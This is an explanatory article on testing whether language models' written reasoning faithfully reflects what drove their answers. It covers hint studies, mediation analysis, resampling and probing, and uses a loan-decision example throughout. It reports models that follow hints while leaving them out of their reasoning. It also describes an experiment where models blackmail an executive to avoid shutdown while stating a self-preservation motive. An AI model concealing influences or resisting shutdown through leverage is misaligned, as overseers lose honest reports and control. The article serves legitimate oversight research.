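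The choice of hint affects the score. If a hint points to the right answer, the model may have reached that answer on the second attempt without using the hint, in which case an explanation that omits the hint is accurate. The 2026 paper *CRoS* therefore uses only wrong hints, on questions the model answers correctly without them. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model that changes its answer on a question with four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

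A model can seem open about its reasons when tested with incorrect hints but not when tested with correct ones. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong incorrect hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of the correct ones. The correct hints still affected its behavior, since R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. The model probably mentions an incorrect hint because it conflicts with its own working, while a hint that agrees with the working can go unmentioned. If so, the model could easily omit the colleague's note, which pointed the same way as the short job tenure and left no conflict to resolve.

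### Twelve open-weight models

Until 2026, most hint tests covered only a few models. Young's *Lie to Me* tested twelve open-weight models from nine families on 498 exam questions. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, a general exam set, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, so differences in results between hints could not come from the choice of option.

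Five of the hints were text: an expert professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given in an earlier conversation, an answer key in metadata tags, the answer expected by an automated grader, and an answer obtained from a database without authorization. The sixth moved the target option to position A. Young dropped it from the main analysis because it had influenced only 186 answers. With the text hints, models switched from their original answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Averaged over all the hints, the switch rate ranged from 20.2% of runs for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

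Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. It found that 69.7% did, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict how often it acknowledged the hint. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the second-highest rate although it uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token.

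The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. Models acknowledged their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and the professor (53.9%) least often, and the grader (77.7%) and the stolen key (79.4%) most often. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4% of cases and the professor in 24.2%. Models mentioned hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that applied social pressure, whereas Young had predicted that they would mention obvious hints more often than subtle ones. One possible reason is that training encourages models to point out ethical problems, and deferring to an expert does not look like one. A note with a colleague's recommendation also applies social pressure, so a high overall score for the bank's model would be poor evidence that it reports such notes.

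DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the gap. The hosted model may also have changed between the studies, and the two judges may have used different standards. Young ran each condition only once, with random sampling turned off. Hosted models can still vary a little between identical requests, so a few of the 10,276 switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. The test counts these cases as failures if the chain doesn't mention the hint.

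### Hints and newer models

Recent frontier models still follow planted hints, though newer Claude models follow wrong ones less often than their predecessors did, which leaves fewer cases to score. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested eleven models from six families with simple hints, which give the answer away, and complex hints, which require some computation to use. The models followed simple hints without disclosing them at a rate well above the baseline, but for complex hints the rate was close to the baseline. This agrees with an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues on Gemini models, and it suggests that a model can't easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning when it needs that reasoning to use the hint. The colleague's note is a simple hint because it requires no computation.

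Dhoot also separates how often a model follows a hint from how often it conceals a hint it followed. The usual hint-test score measures only concealment. A model that follows 5% of hints and conceals 80% of those scores poorly, while one that follows 40% and conceals 10% of those scores well, but both give a misleading account in 4% of all cases.

A model can also partly disclose what influenced its answer. In a chain of thought that Dhoot quotes, Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the answer to a biology question should be A, then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." A reader can tell from this that something other than the biology favored D, even if the model never names it.

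### What counts as a mention

A person or program has to decide whether each chain of thought mentions the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found the hint in 74.4% of them. A two-stage classifier accepted every pattern match and passed the remaining chains to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, was asked whether the answer depended on the hint, and its figure was the 69.7% reported in *Lie to Me*.

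| Hint | Patterns, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All cases | 82.6% | 69.7% |

(Young also gives rates by hint for the patterns alone, but they average about 82% and not the stated 74.4%, so one of those sets of figures must be wrong.)

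In 883 cases involving the professor's suggestion, the two-stage classifier found an acknowledgment and Claude did not. The reverse happened in only 2. A typical chain of thought among the 883 contains the professor's suggestion of B, an analysis of the chemistry and a statement that the model reached B independently. The pattern list counts this as a mention. Claude accepts the analysis as the reason for the answer, treats the professor's suggestion as incidental and does not count it as an acknowledgment.

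Young regards both readings as defensible, but they answer different questions. In these cases, the model chose another option without the hint and switched to B with it. If the hint caused the switch, a chain of thought that claims the model reached B independently is false, even though it mentions the professor. The mention is still useful because it shows a careful reader which factor to test. In the loan example, "a colleague recommended declining, but I assessed the file independently" would likewise be false if the recommendation caused the decision, but it would identify the recommendation as a factor to test.

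Claude applied a looser standard for metadata than the other classifier. It counted phrases like "the expected format" as references to the hidden answer key, which no pattern would catch. The panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of each chain, perhaps a thousand tokens, while the median chain for one model was 3,818 tokens long.

Changing the classifier also reorders the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve with the two-stage classifier (98.9%) but seventh with Claude (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts. Young recommends publishing a range, here 69.7% to 82.6%, together with the exact instructions given to any judge. No human labeled the cases, so we can't tell from this study which classifier was most accurate.

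For a single refusal, the bank can avoid much of this by having a person read the chain. That person should record separately whether the chain mentions the note and whether it gives the note as a reason for refusing.

### Tests without a planted hint

A model might treat an artificial hint differently from the ordinary contents of a prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for contradictions in answers to questions without such hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "no" to both, with a sensible argument each time, can't have applied the same rule both times.

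Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, with the explanation that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs. Its explanation in one of those runs was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation looks reasonable when read alone.

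The study covered 4,834 such pairs and 15 frontier models, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that family of questions leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 points, and it did worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions distinguish a systematic lean from ignorance, which would produce errors in both directions.

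GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.49% of pairs flagged, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku with 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens had 0.04%, or two pairs. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly, because it now made up reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

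With thousands of pairs and ten responses to each question, some contradictions will appear by chance. To check this, the team collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria. Rewording a question may also change which facts the model recalls, and its stated reasoning from those facts may then be the real basis for its answer. This explanation is harder to rule out, but the researchers think it is unlikely to account for all the contradictions, since models sometimes kept their facts for one version and altered them for the other, and since the lean toward one answer was partly detectable in the activations before the reasoning began. They still describe their evidence on the cause as preliminary.

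The best models' near-zero scores on the reversed questions don't conflict with their much worse results in hint tests. The reversed questions can reveal only influences that push both answers the same way, so a model can answer consistently about X and Y and still leave a professor's hint out of its explanation. In the loan case, the bank could ask in some runs whether to refuse the application and in others whether to approve it. If the model answered yes to both, or no to both, the bank could put little trust in its stated reasons. Consistent answers wouldn't show whether the colleague's note had influenced the decision.

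*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) tests the ordinary contents of a prompt more directly. The method gives two scores to each whole concept, such as a person's employment history. The causal effect is how much the model's answers change when the concept's value changes. The explanation-implied effect is based on the probability that the model's explanation presents the concept as having influenced the answer, both for the original question and for the altered versions. Explanations are faithful to the extent that the two scores correspond, so that they often cite concepts with large effects and rarely cite those with negligible effects.

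To extend the loan test, the bank would collect the explanations from all its runs and count how often they cite each factor. If nearly all cited job tenure and almost none cited the note, the explanations would wrongly imply that job tenure affected the decisions more than the note did. Counting across runs also guards against judging the model by one unrepresentative explanation.

### Is an omission unfaithful or only incomplete?

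Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave out hints, but argue that a hint test measures only whether a model reports a known influence. A chain of thought that fails the test may still give a correct but incomplete description of how the model reached its answer. A chain can also pass by mentioning a hint that did not drive the decision.

They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models, three sets of reasoning questions and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the chains in which the model switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. They then ran two other tests on the chains that did not mention it. One replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. The other alters the model's parameters to make it unlearn one written step at a time, and checks whether its answer changes when it responds without a chain.

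In many settings, more than 20% of the failing chains passed the ellipsis test, and the share reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint. For the same model, at least half of the chains eligible for the unlearning test passed it in every setting. In two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, up to 72% of failing chains passed the ellipsis test. Using mediation analysis, Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence can act through written reasoning that never mentions the hint.

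These tests show that the written reasoning often affected the decision, which is good evidence that it wasn't just a story added afterwards. They don't show that the reasoning included what made the difference. A chain that argues for the hinted option can push the model toward that option without mentioning the hint. The unlearning test is also lenient, because a whole chain passes if just one step is influential.

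Their other argument is about sampling. If a chain omits the hint because it is a compressed report, other chains for the same question should sometimes include it. They drew 128 responses per question and defined a measure called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. When *n* responses follow the hint and *c* of those mention it,

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

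where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For Gemma-3-4B with a hint from a professor, the measure came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and for hints in metadata or in visual marks on the options, extra samples made little difference. With Qwen-3-32B the measure rose for all three kinds.

A model can have a high faithful@k even when any one explanation is unlikely to mention the hint. If 10 of 100 chains mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.84. The applicant receives one letter, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure.

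Zaman and Srivastava respond to the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that if models mentioned hints only occasionally and at random, drawing more responses should increase mentions similarly for every kind of hint, and it didn't. But different starting rates are enough to produce this pattern. If a model mentions one kind of hint in 10% of responses, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen independent draws is more than 80%. If it mentions another kind in 0.2% of responses, that chance is only 3%, which would look flat on a graph.

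The language model that judged the chains was also unreliable at detecting mentions. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures come from one sample, it reported a mention in roughly one in ten chains that had none, so over sixteen draws it would usually report at least one false mention. The flat results for the other hints suggest that it made fewer false reports there. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on chains without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but this does not show whether the sampling figures are accurate.

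An explanation that omits a decisive factor misleads the reader, even if the omission was only to keep it short. Brevity could explain leaving out minor influences, but not why a one-sentence explanation mentions a factor with an effect of 0.06 and omits one with an effect of 0.50, since "a colleague advised against the loan" would have taken no more room.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why a model might leave the larger factor out of its explanation. The sentences in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach an answer, and a sentence crediting the hint may not help with that. On this account, the model isn't necessarily hiding anything, but its reasoning was never selected to inform a reader, and the length of that reasoning doesn't indicate what it leaves out.

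How much an omission matters also depends on what the reader needs. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that written reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. A developer monitoring thousands of chains can still detect a factor that most of them omit, as long as some mention it. Similarly, if one chain in ten mentions the colleague's note, the bank could read sixteen chains for the same file and would probably find at least one mention. It could then delete the note and count the refusals.

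## Testing whether the decision depended on the written reasoning

Deleting the colleague's note lowers the loan model's refusal rate from 0.80 to 0.30, so the note affected the decision, but the deletion doesn't show how. The note may have changed the model's chain of thought, which then led to the refusal, or it may have made refusal more likely regardless of what the model wrote. A bank that wants to offer the written reasoning as an explanation needs to know which happened, because text that had no influence on a decision is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

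### Two routes to the answer

The two possible routes look like this:

```
prompt ───→ written reasoning ───→ answer
   │                                  ↑
   └──────────────────────────────────┘
```

The note's total effect is how much the refusal probability changes when the bank adds the note to the file and the model reasons again from scratch. The mediated effect, which many papers call the indirect effect, is the part that passes through the written reasoning, and the direct effect is the part that does not.

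To separate the two, the bank swaps reasoning between runs. It first runs the model on the file without the note and saves the chains of thought. Then it restores the note, inserts a saved chain in place of the model's own, and has the model decide immediately. Suppose the model refuses in 60% of these runs.

| File | Reasoning comes from a run | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | With the note | 0.80 |
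| With the note | Without the note | 0.60 |
| Without the note | Without the note | 0.30 |

direct effect: 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

mediated effect: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

The two effects add up to the total of 0.50, so three-fifths of the note's influence did not pass through the text. Distinguishing 0.80 from 0.60 takes about 80 runs of each kind, according to the sample-size formula used for counterfactual inputs. Each run should use a different saved chain, because 80 answers to the same chain would show only that chain's effect. The bank should also remove each chain's closing sentence announcing the verdict, or the model may copy that verdict.

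These definitions follow *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's natural direct effect is the change in recovery if every patient took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Researchers can rarely measure this in people because they cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But a bank can run a language model on the same file both ways, so it can make the swap in an ordinary experiment.

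The split can depend on the order of the swaps. The bank could instead start from the file without the note and paste in reasoning from runs that had it. It would have to leave out any reasoning that mentions the note, because the note isn't in the file. Suppose the model then refuses with probability 0.40. Changing the reasoning first adds 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and restoring the note afterwards adds 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The total is still 0.50, but the mediated share falls from 40% to 20%.

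Both orders are valid. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the effects from the first order "pure" direct and "total" indirect, and those from the second "total" direct and "pure" indirect. The two orders give different splits because the note and the reasoning reinforce each other. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example, in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to treat the disease. Neither the drug nor the protein does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero when measured from the untreated state, even though the treatment works. A bank that reports a split should therefore give all four refusal rates.

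Paul, West and colleagues applied this analysis to twelve language models, all older than today's reasoning models, in *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024). They had GPT-4 alter each question, so that, for example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune. They then swapped the reasoning between the two versions. On school arithmetic problems, the swap lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 percentage points and GPT-4's by only 21. Across the study, GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning.

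Paul and colleagues conclude that the models do not reliably use their reasoning steps. But if a model is asked about Vulcan and its reasoning contains a paragraph about Neptune, it is reasonable for the model to ignore that paragraph. The model's answer is therefore weak evidence of how much it relies on reasoning that fits the question.

### The first tests of written reasoning

The basic interventions come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods.

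In the first method, early answering, the tester cuts the chain of reasoning after some sentence and asks the model to answer at once. If the answer is the same as with the full chain, the model didn't need the rest of the text to produce it. The text may still be true, because the model may have worked through the same considerations internally before writing them down. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful. If the answer changes, the model depended on the missing text, though the written reasoning may still omit other causes.

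The second method inserts a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and lets the model write the rest. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the testers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and picked 4.67% even though 7.2% was available. The model had clearly used the altered sentence. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored the sentence or read it closely enough to correct the mistake.

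Lanham and colleagues summarised both tests with a score that is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the chain.

| Questions | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (general exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
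| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, presumably because it made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on its reasoning.

The other two methods check whether the text could help the model for reasons other than its meaning. In the paraphrasing test, another model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but the text could still carry a signal that survives rewording, such as the order in which the options come up. The filler test replaces the chain with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time that a longer text allows did not by itself explain the benefit of reasoning. However,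 a model not trained on rows of dots may be unable to use time that it could use while writing sentences. The ellipsis test of Zaman and Srivastava is a shorter version of the filler test.

On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion, probably because a more capable model can answer more of the questions without writing anything down.

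In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) repeated the simplest test, comparing answers with and without reasoning, on four newer models and 100 school arithmetic problems. In single responses, reasoning changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. When Mehta drew five responses to each problem, Claude's figure rose to 89%. But drawing more responses from the same prompt can't change the average response, so at least one of Claude's figures must reflect a measurement fault. Even a sound figure would show only how often the model needed its reasoning, as Mehta notes, and not whether the reasoning influenced its other answers.

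### Measuring one step at a time

A chain that mattered as a whole may contain many sentences that did not. Recent methods try to give each step its own score.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose Normalized Logit Difference Decay, or NLDD. Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The method takes the highest logit of a correct answer, subtracts the highest logit of any other token, and divides by *S*, the typical spread of the model's logits. The result, *LD*, measures how firmly the model favors the correct answer. The tester computes it once with the intact chain and once with a chain that ends in a corrupted step:

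NLDD = 100 × (*LD*<sub>clean</sub> − *LD*<sub>corrupt</sub>) / |*LD*<sub>clean</sub>|

NLDD is the percentage of the correct token's lead that the model loses when a step is corrupted. If the lead falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. A value above 100 means that a wrong token has overtaken the correct one, and a value below zero means that the corruption has increased the lead. Ye and colleagues introduce *S* to make different models comparable, but it is the same in every term and cancels out.

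They tested three fairly small models, with 100 problems per task. The corruptions were minor, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" or "every" to "no" in a logical rule. The table gives the average NLDD on two of the tasks, where each model answered at least 99% of problems correctly.

| Model | Logic puzzles | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
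| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

Models with equal accuracy can use their written reasoning very differently. Gemma solved nearly every logic puzzle, yet it favored the correct answer more strongly when its chain of reasoning ended in a false step than when the chain was intact. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, and that the reasoning interfered.

The design doesn't fully support such readings, because a corrupted chain stops at the corrupted step while the intact one runs to the end. A low score may mean that the earlier steps were already enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, and a high score may come from losing the later steps rather than from the error. They describe a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the chain, beyond which steps contribute little. But their results place it anywhere from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, and for two of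 the three models on the logic puzzles it was the last step.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid corrupted text altogether. To score a sentence *S*<sub>i</sub>, they let the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. In the second set the model writes a new sentence *T*<sub>i</sub> in its place and carries on. They discard the continuations in which *T*<sub>i</sub> means much the same as *S*<sub>i</sub>, then compare the final answers:

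importance(*S*<sub>i</sub>) = D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(*A*′ | *T*<sub>i</sub> ≉ *S*<sub>i</sub>) ‖ p(*A*) ]

*A* is the final answer when the sentence stays, *A*′ is the answer when the model replaces it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. If the loan model refused in 80% of the continuations that keep a sentence and in 60% of those that replace it, the sentence's importance would be 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference of 20 percentage points is more informative because it shows the direction of the effect, which the divergence does not.

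The study examined 20 reasoning chains, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 working on hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work were more important than those that recalled facts or contained calculations.

One problem was how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was at first heading towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led it to the correct answer, 19. Early answering misses the importance of this sentence because it makes the model answer before carrying out the plan. Resampling lets the model carry out the plan first. In a chain of reasoning about a loan, a sentence such as "I should look at employment stability first" might likewise contribute more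 to a refusal than the later remark about eight months, though few people would list it as a reason.

Bogdan and colleagues studied only 20 chains from one model. They chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, because they needed answers that varied to measure an effect. They also compared their scores with those from an internal method, which blocks the network's attention to one sentence and records the effect on later ones. The two sets of scores correlated positively for 19 of the 20 chains, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

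### Reasoning after the answer is fixed

A model may keep weighing the options in writing after its answer is practically certain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a chain, they predicted the final answer in three ways. They used a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations) and early answering, and they asked another language model which answer, if any, the text so far pointed to.

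On MMLU questions, many of which mainly require recall, the probe and early answering were highly accurate from the start of the chain, long before the text pointed to an answer. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe, early answering and the reader all started near chance and improved at similar rates. To measure this contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, and averaged the gap over the chain. A value near zero means the answer appeared in the text about as fast as it formed in the activations.

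| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For gpt-oss a considerable gap remains even on the hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that the text keeps pace.

One question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave the eventual answer more than 90% confidence before R1 had written a word. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence never changed. For a question like this, most of the written reasoning can be dropped. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU questions, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

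Other passages did reflect a change inside the network. Sentences in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realization were less than half as common in chains where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step) as in the rest (0.045). But Boppana and colleagues found that either such a sentence or a shift in the probe's prediction could come first, depending on the model and the questions.

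After a probe becomes confident, the remaining text can still change the answer. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would have been right for an older version. At step 38, R1 turned to the version that the question specified, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping the chain at 90% confidence would have cut off the step that corrected the answer.

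The loan decision probably resembles the recall questions more than the science ones, since a refusal requires no long calculation. The bank could check by asking the model for a decision before it writes any reasoning and again after each paragraph. If the refusal rate is close to 0.80 from the start, the written reasoning probably didn't produce the decision, even if it appears to be a careful assessment of the applicant's record.

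### When the test changes the result

Most of these tests put text into the chain that the model would never have written there. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant at a company reads emails showing that it is about to be shut down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's other chains. For comparison, they had the model continue from the same point many times and kept the continuations that happened to express the same idea.

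The inserted sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, even when the same model had written them in another chain. Sentences resampled from the model on the spot had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the resampled ones. A tester who relied on handwritten edits would have concluded that expressions of doubt hardly matter.

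Redundancy can also hide a step's role. The Hydra effect showed this for components inside a network, and it happens in written reasoning too, because a model may restate a deleted idea two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole chain. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's "resilience". They measured a sentence's importance only in chains free of its idea.

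Under the simpler measure, all kinds of sentence in the blackmail chains looked about equally important. With repeated ideas removed, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds of removal, and losing them changed almost nothing (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Macar and colleagues found no evidence that stating a self-preservation motive contributed to the decision, although a reader of these chains would naturally take self-preservation for the motive. They caution that a motive could still be at work in the network without depending on that sentence.

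Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, argue that measuring the effect of a reasoning step can alter that effect. They had the small model gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in steps. To add 111 + 435, for example, the model first reaches 511 and then writes "511 + 30 = 541". If it uses the written 511, changing that number to 611 should make it write 641. Across five kinds of step, the model followed such changes 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original number instead of the changed one about half the time.

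When a digit was altered in the step that adds the tens, the model followed the change in 21.1% of cases. Kang and colleagues then repeated the test while forcing the model to use attention patterns recorded from undisturbed runs on other sums, and it followed the change in 73.3% of cases. With patterns recorded from runs that also contained an altered digit, the figure was 14.7%, so freezing the attention did not by itself cause the increase. The best explanation is that an inconsistent digit makes the model draw information from elsewhere, and that altering the digit alone badly understates how much the model uses the step in an ordinary run.

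They also let the model write freely after an edit and labeled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong sum in 3.3%. In the other 23.3%, it reached the right sum without mentioning the error, either by inventing an extra step or by ignoring what it had written. An open correction may mean that the model uses its written reasoning, but it could also happen because the network already had the right sum and the altered line didn't lead to it.

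These results come from one small model on a task that it can probably do without writing anything, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a loan decision, but the problem probably will. When a test finds that editing a step had no effect, the edit may have stopped the model from using its normal method, so that finding should count for less than one that shows an effect. Effects can mislead too, since an edit may cause the model to use a method it doesn't ordinarily use, but the experiments on blackmail and addition both tended to miss real influence.

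Several design choices reduce the damage. Resampling is the best protection when the tester can continue the model's own chain, because every replacement is text the model would write at that point. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since at 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs more than 14,000 continuations. When the tester must edit the chain, a filter can at least remove the strangest results. Ye and colleagues rejected any corrupted step to which the tested model assigned too low a probability, and used paraphrased steps as a control. Freezing the attention helps to show whether the network has started computing its answer in a different way, but it requires access to the weights.

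The loan swap avoids some of these problems because it uses whole chains that the model wrote about nearly the same file. A chain written without the note could still fit poorly with a file that contains one. The bank can check for this by pasting in chains from other runs on the unchanged file. If the refusal rate stays at 0.80, pasting has no effect of its own. If it drops to 0.70, pasting accounts for half of the apparent mediated effect.

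### Reasoning that passes on a cause without naming it

A decision can depend on the model's written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out something that influenced it. Suppose that without the note the model writes "eight months is short, but the applicant's income is steady", and with the note it writes "eight months is too short to show stability". The second sentence could well lead to more refusals. The reasoning would then pass a test of whether the decision depended on it, but readers wouldn't learn that a colleague's advice had influenced the wording.

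Macar and colleagues observed this with hints on exam questions. They used 40 questions where telling a small reasoning model that a professor favored a certain wrong option made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose it. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted option without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of that chain, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

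When researchers pasted more of a hinted chain into a prompt without the hint, the model chose the hinted option more often. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains than in chains written without a hint. Each step in such a chain is only slightly slanted, so an investigator looking for the sentence that contains the lie may find none.

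They found a similar pattern when the model Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a technical job, a task much like the loan decision. Each résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested either a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never mention such a factor in their reasoning, yet the name changed which points the model raised about the résumé, such as whether it described the candidate as overqualified. In a regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted on average for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. A regression can also count sentences that accompany a decision without influencing it, so the true share may be lower.

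The bank already has the data for the same check. It took reasoning chains written when the file included the note, excluded every chain that mentioned the note, and pasted the rest into the file without the note. The refusal rate rose from 0.30 to 0.40. The note therefore made refusals more likely through the reasoning text, even though the file no longer contained the note and the reasoning never mentioned it.

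## Tracing the causes inside the network

Most of the note's influence on the refusal did not pass through the written reasoning, so swapping texts between runs cannot show how it worked. To trace that influence, the bank has to examine the model's activations, which requires the weights. The bank has these if it uses an open-weight model, but with a hosted model only the developer can examine the activations.

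### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching measures what one part of a network contributes by replacing that part's output with the values it would have computed on another prompt. The two prompts should differ in only one respect and line up token for token, so the bank replaces the colleague's note with a harmless one of the same length, recording the date the file arrived, rather than deleting it. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.30 with this note, the same as with no note.

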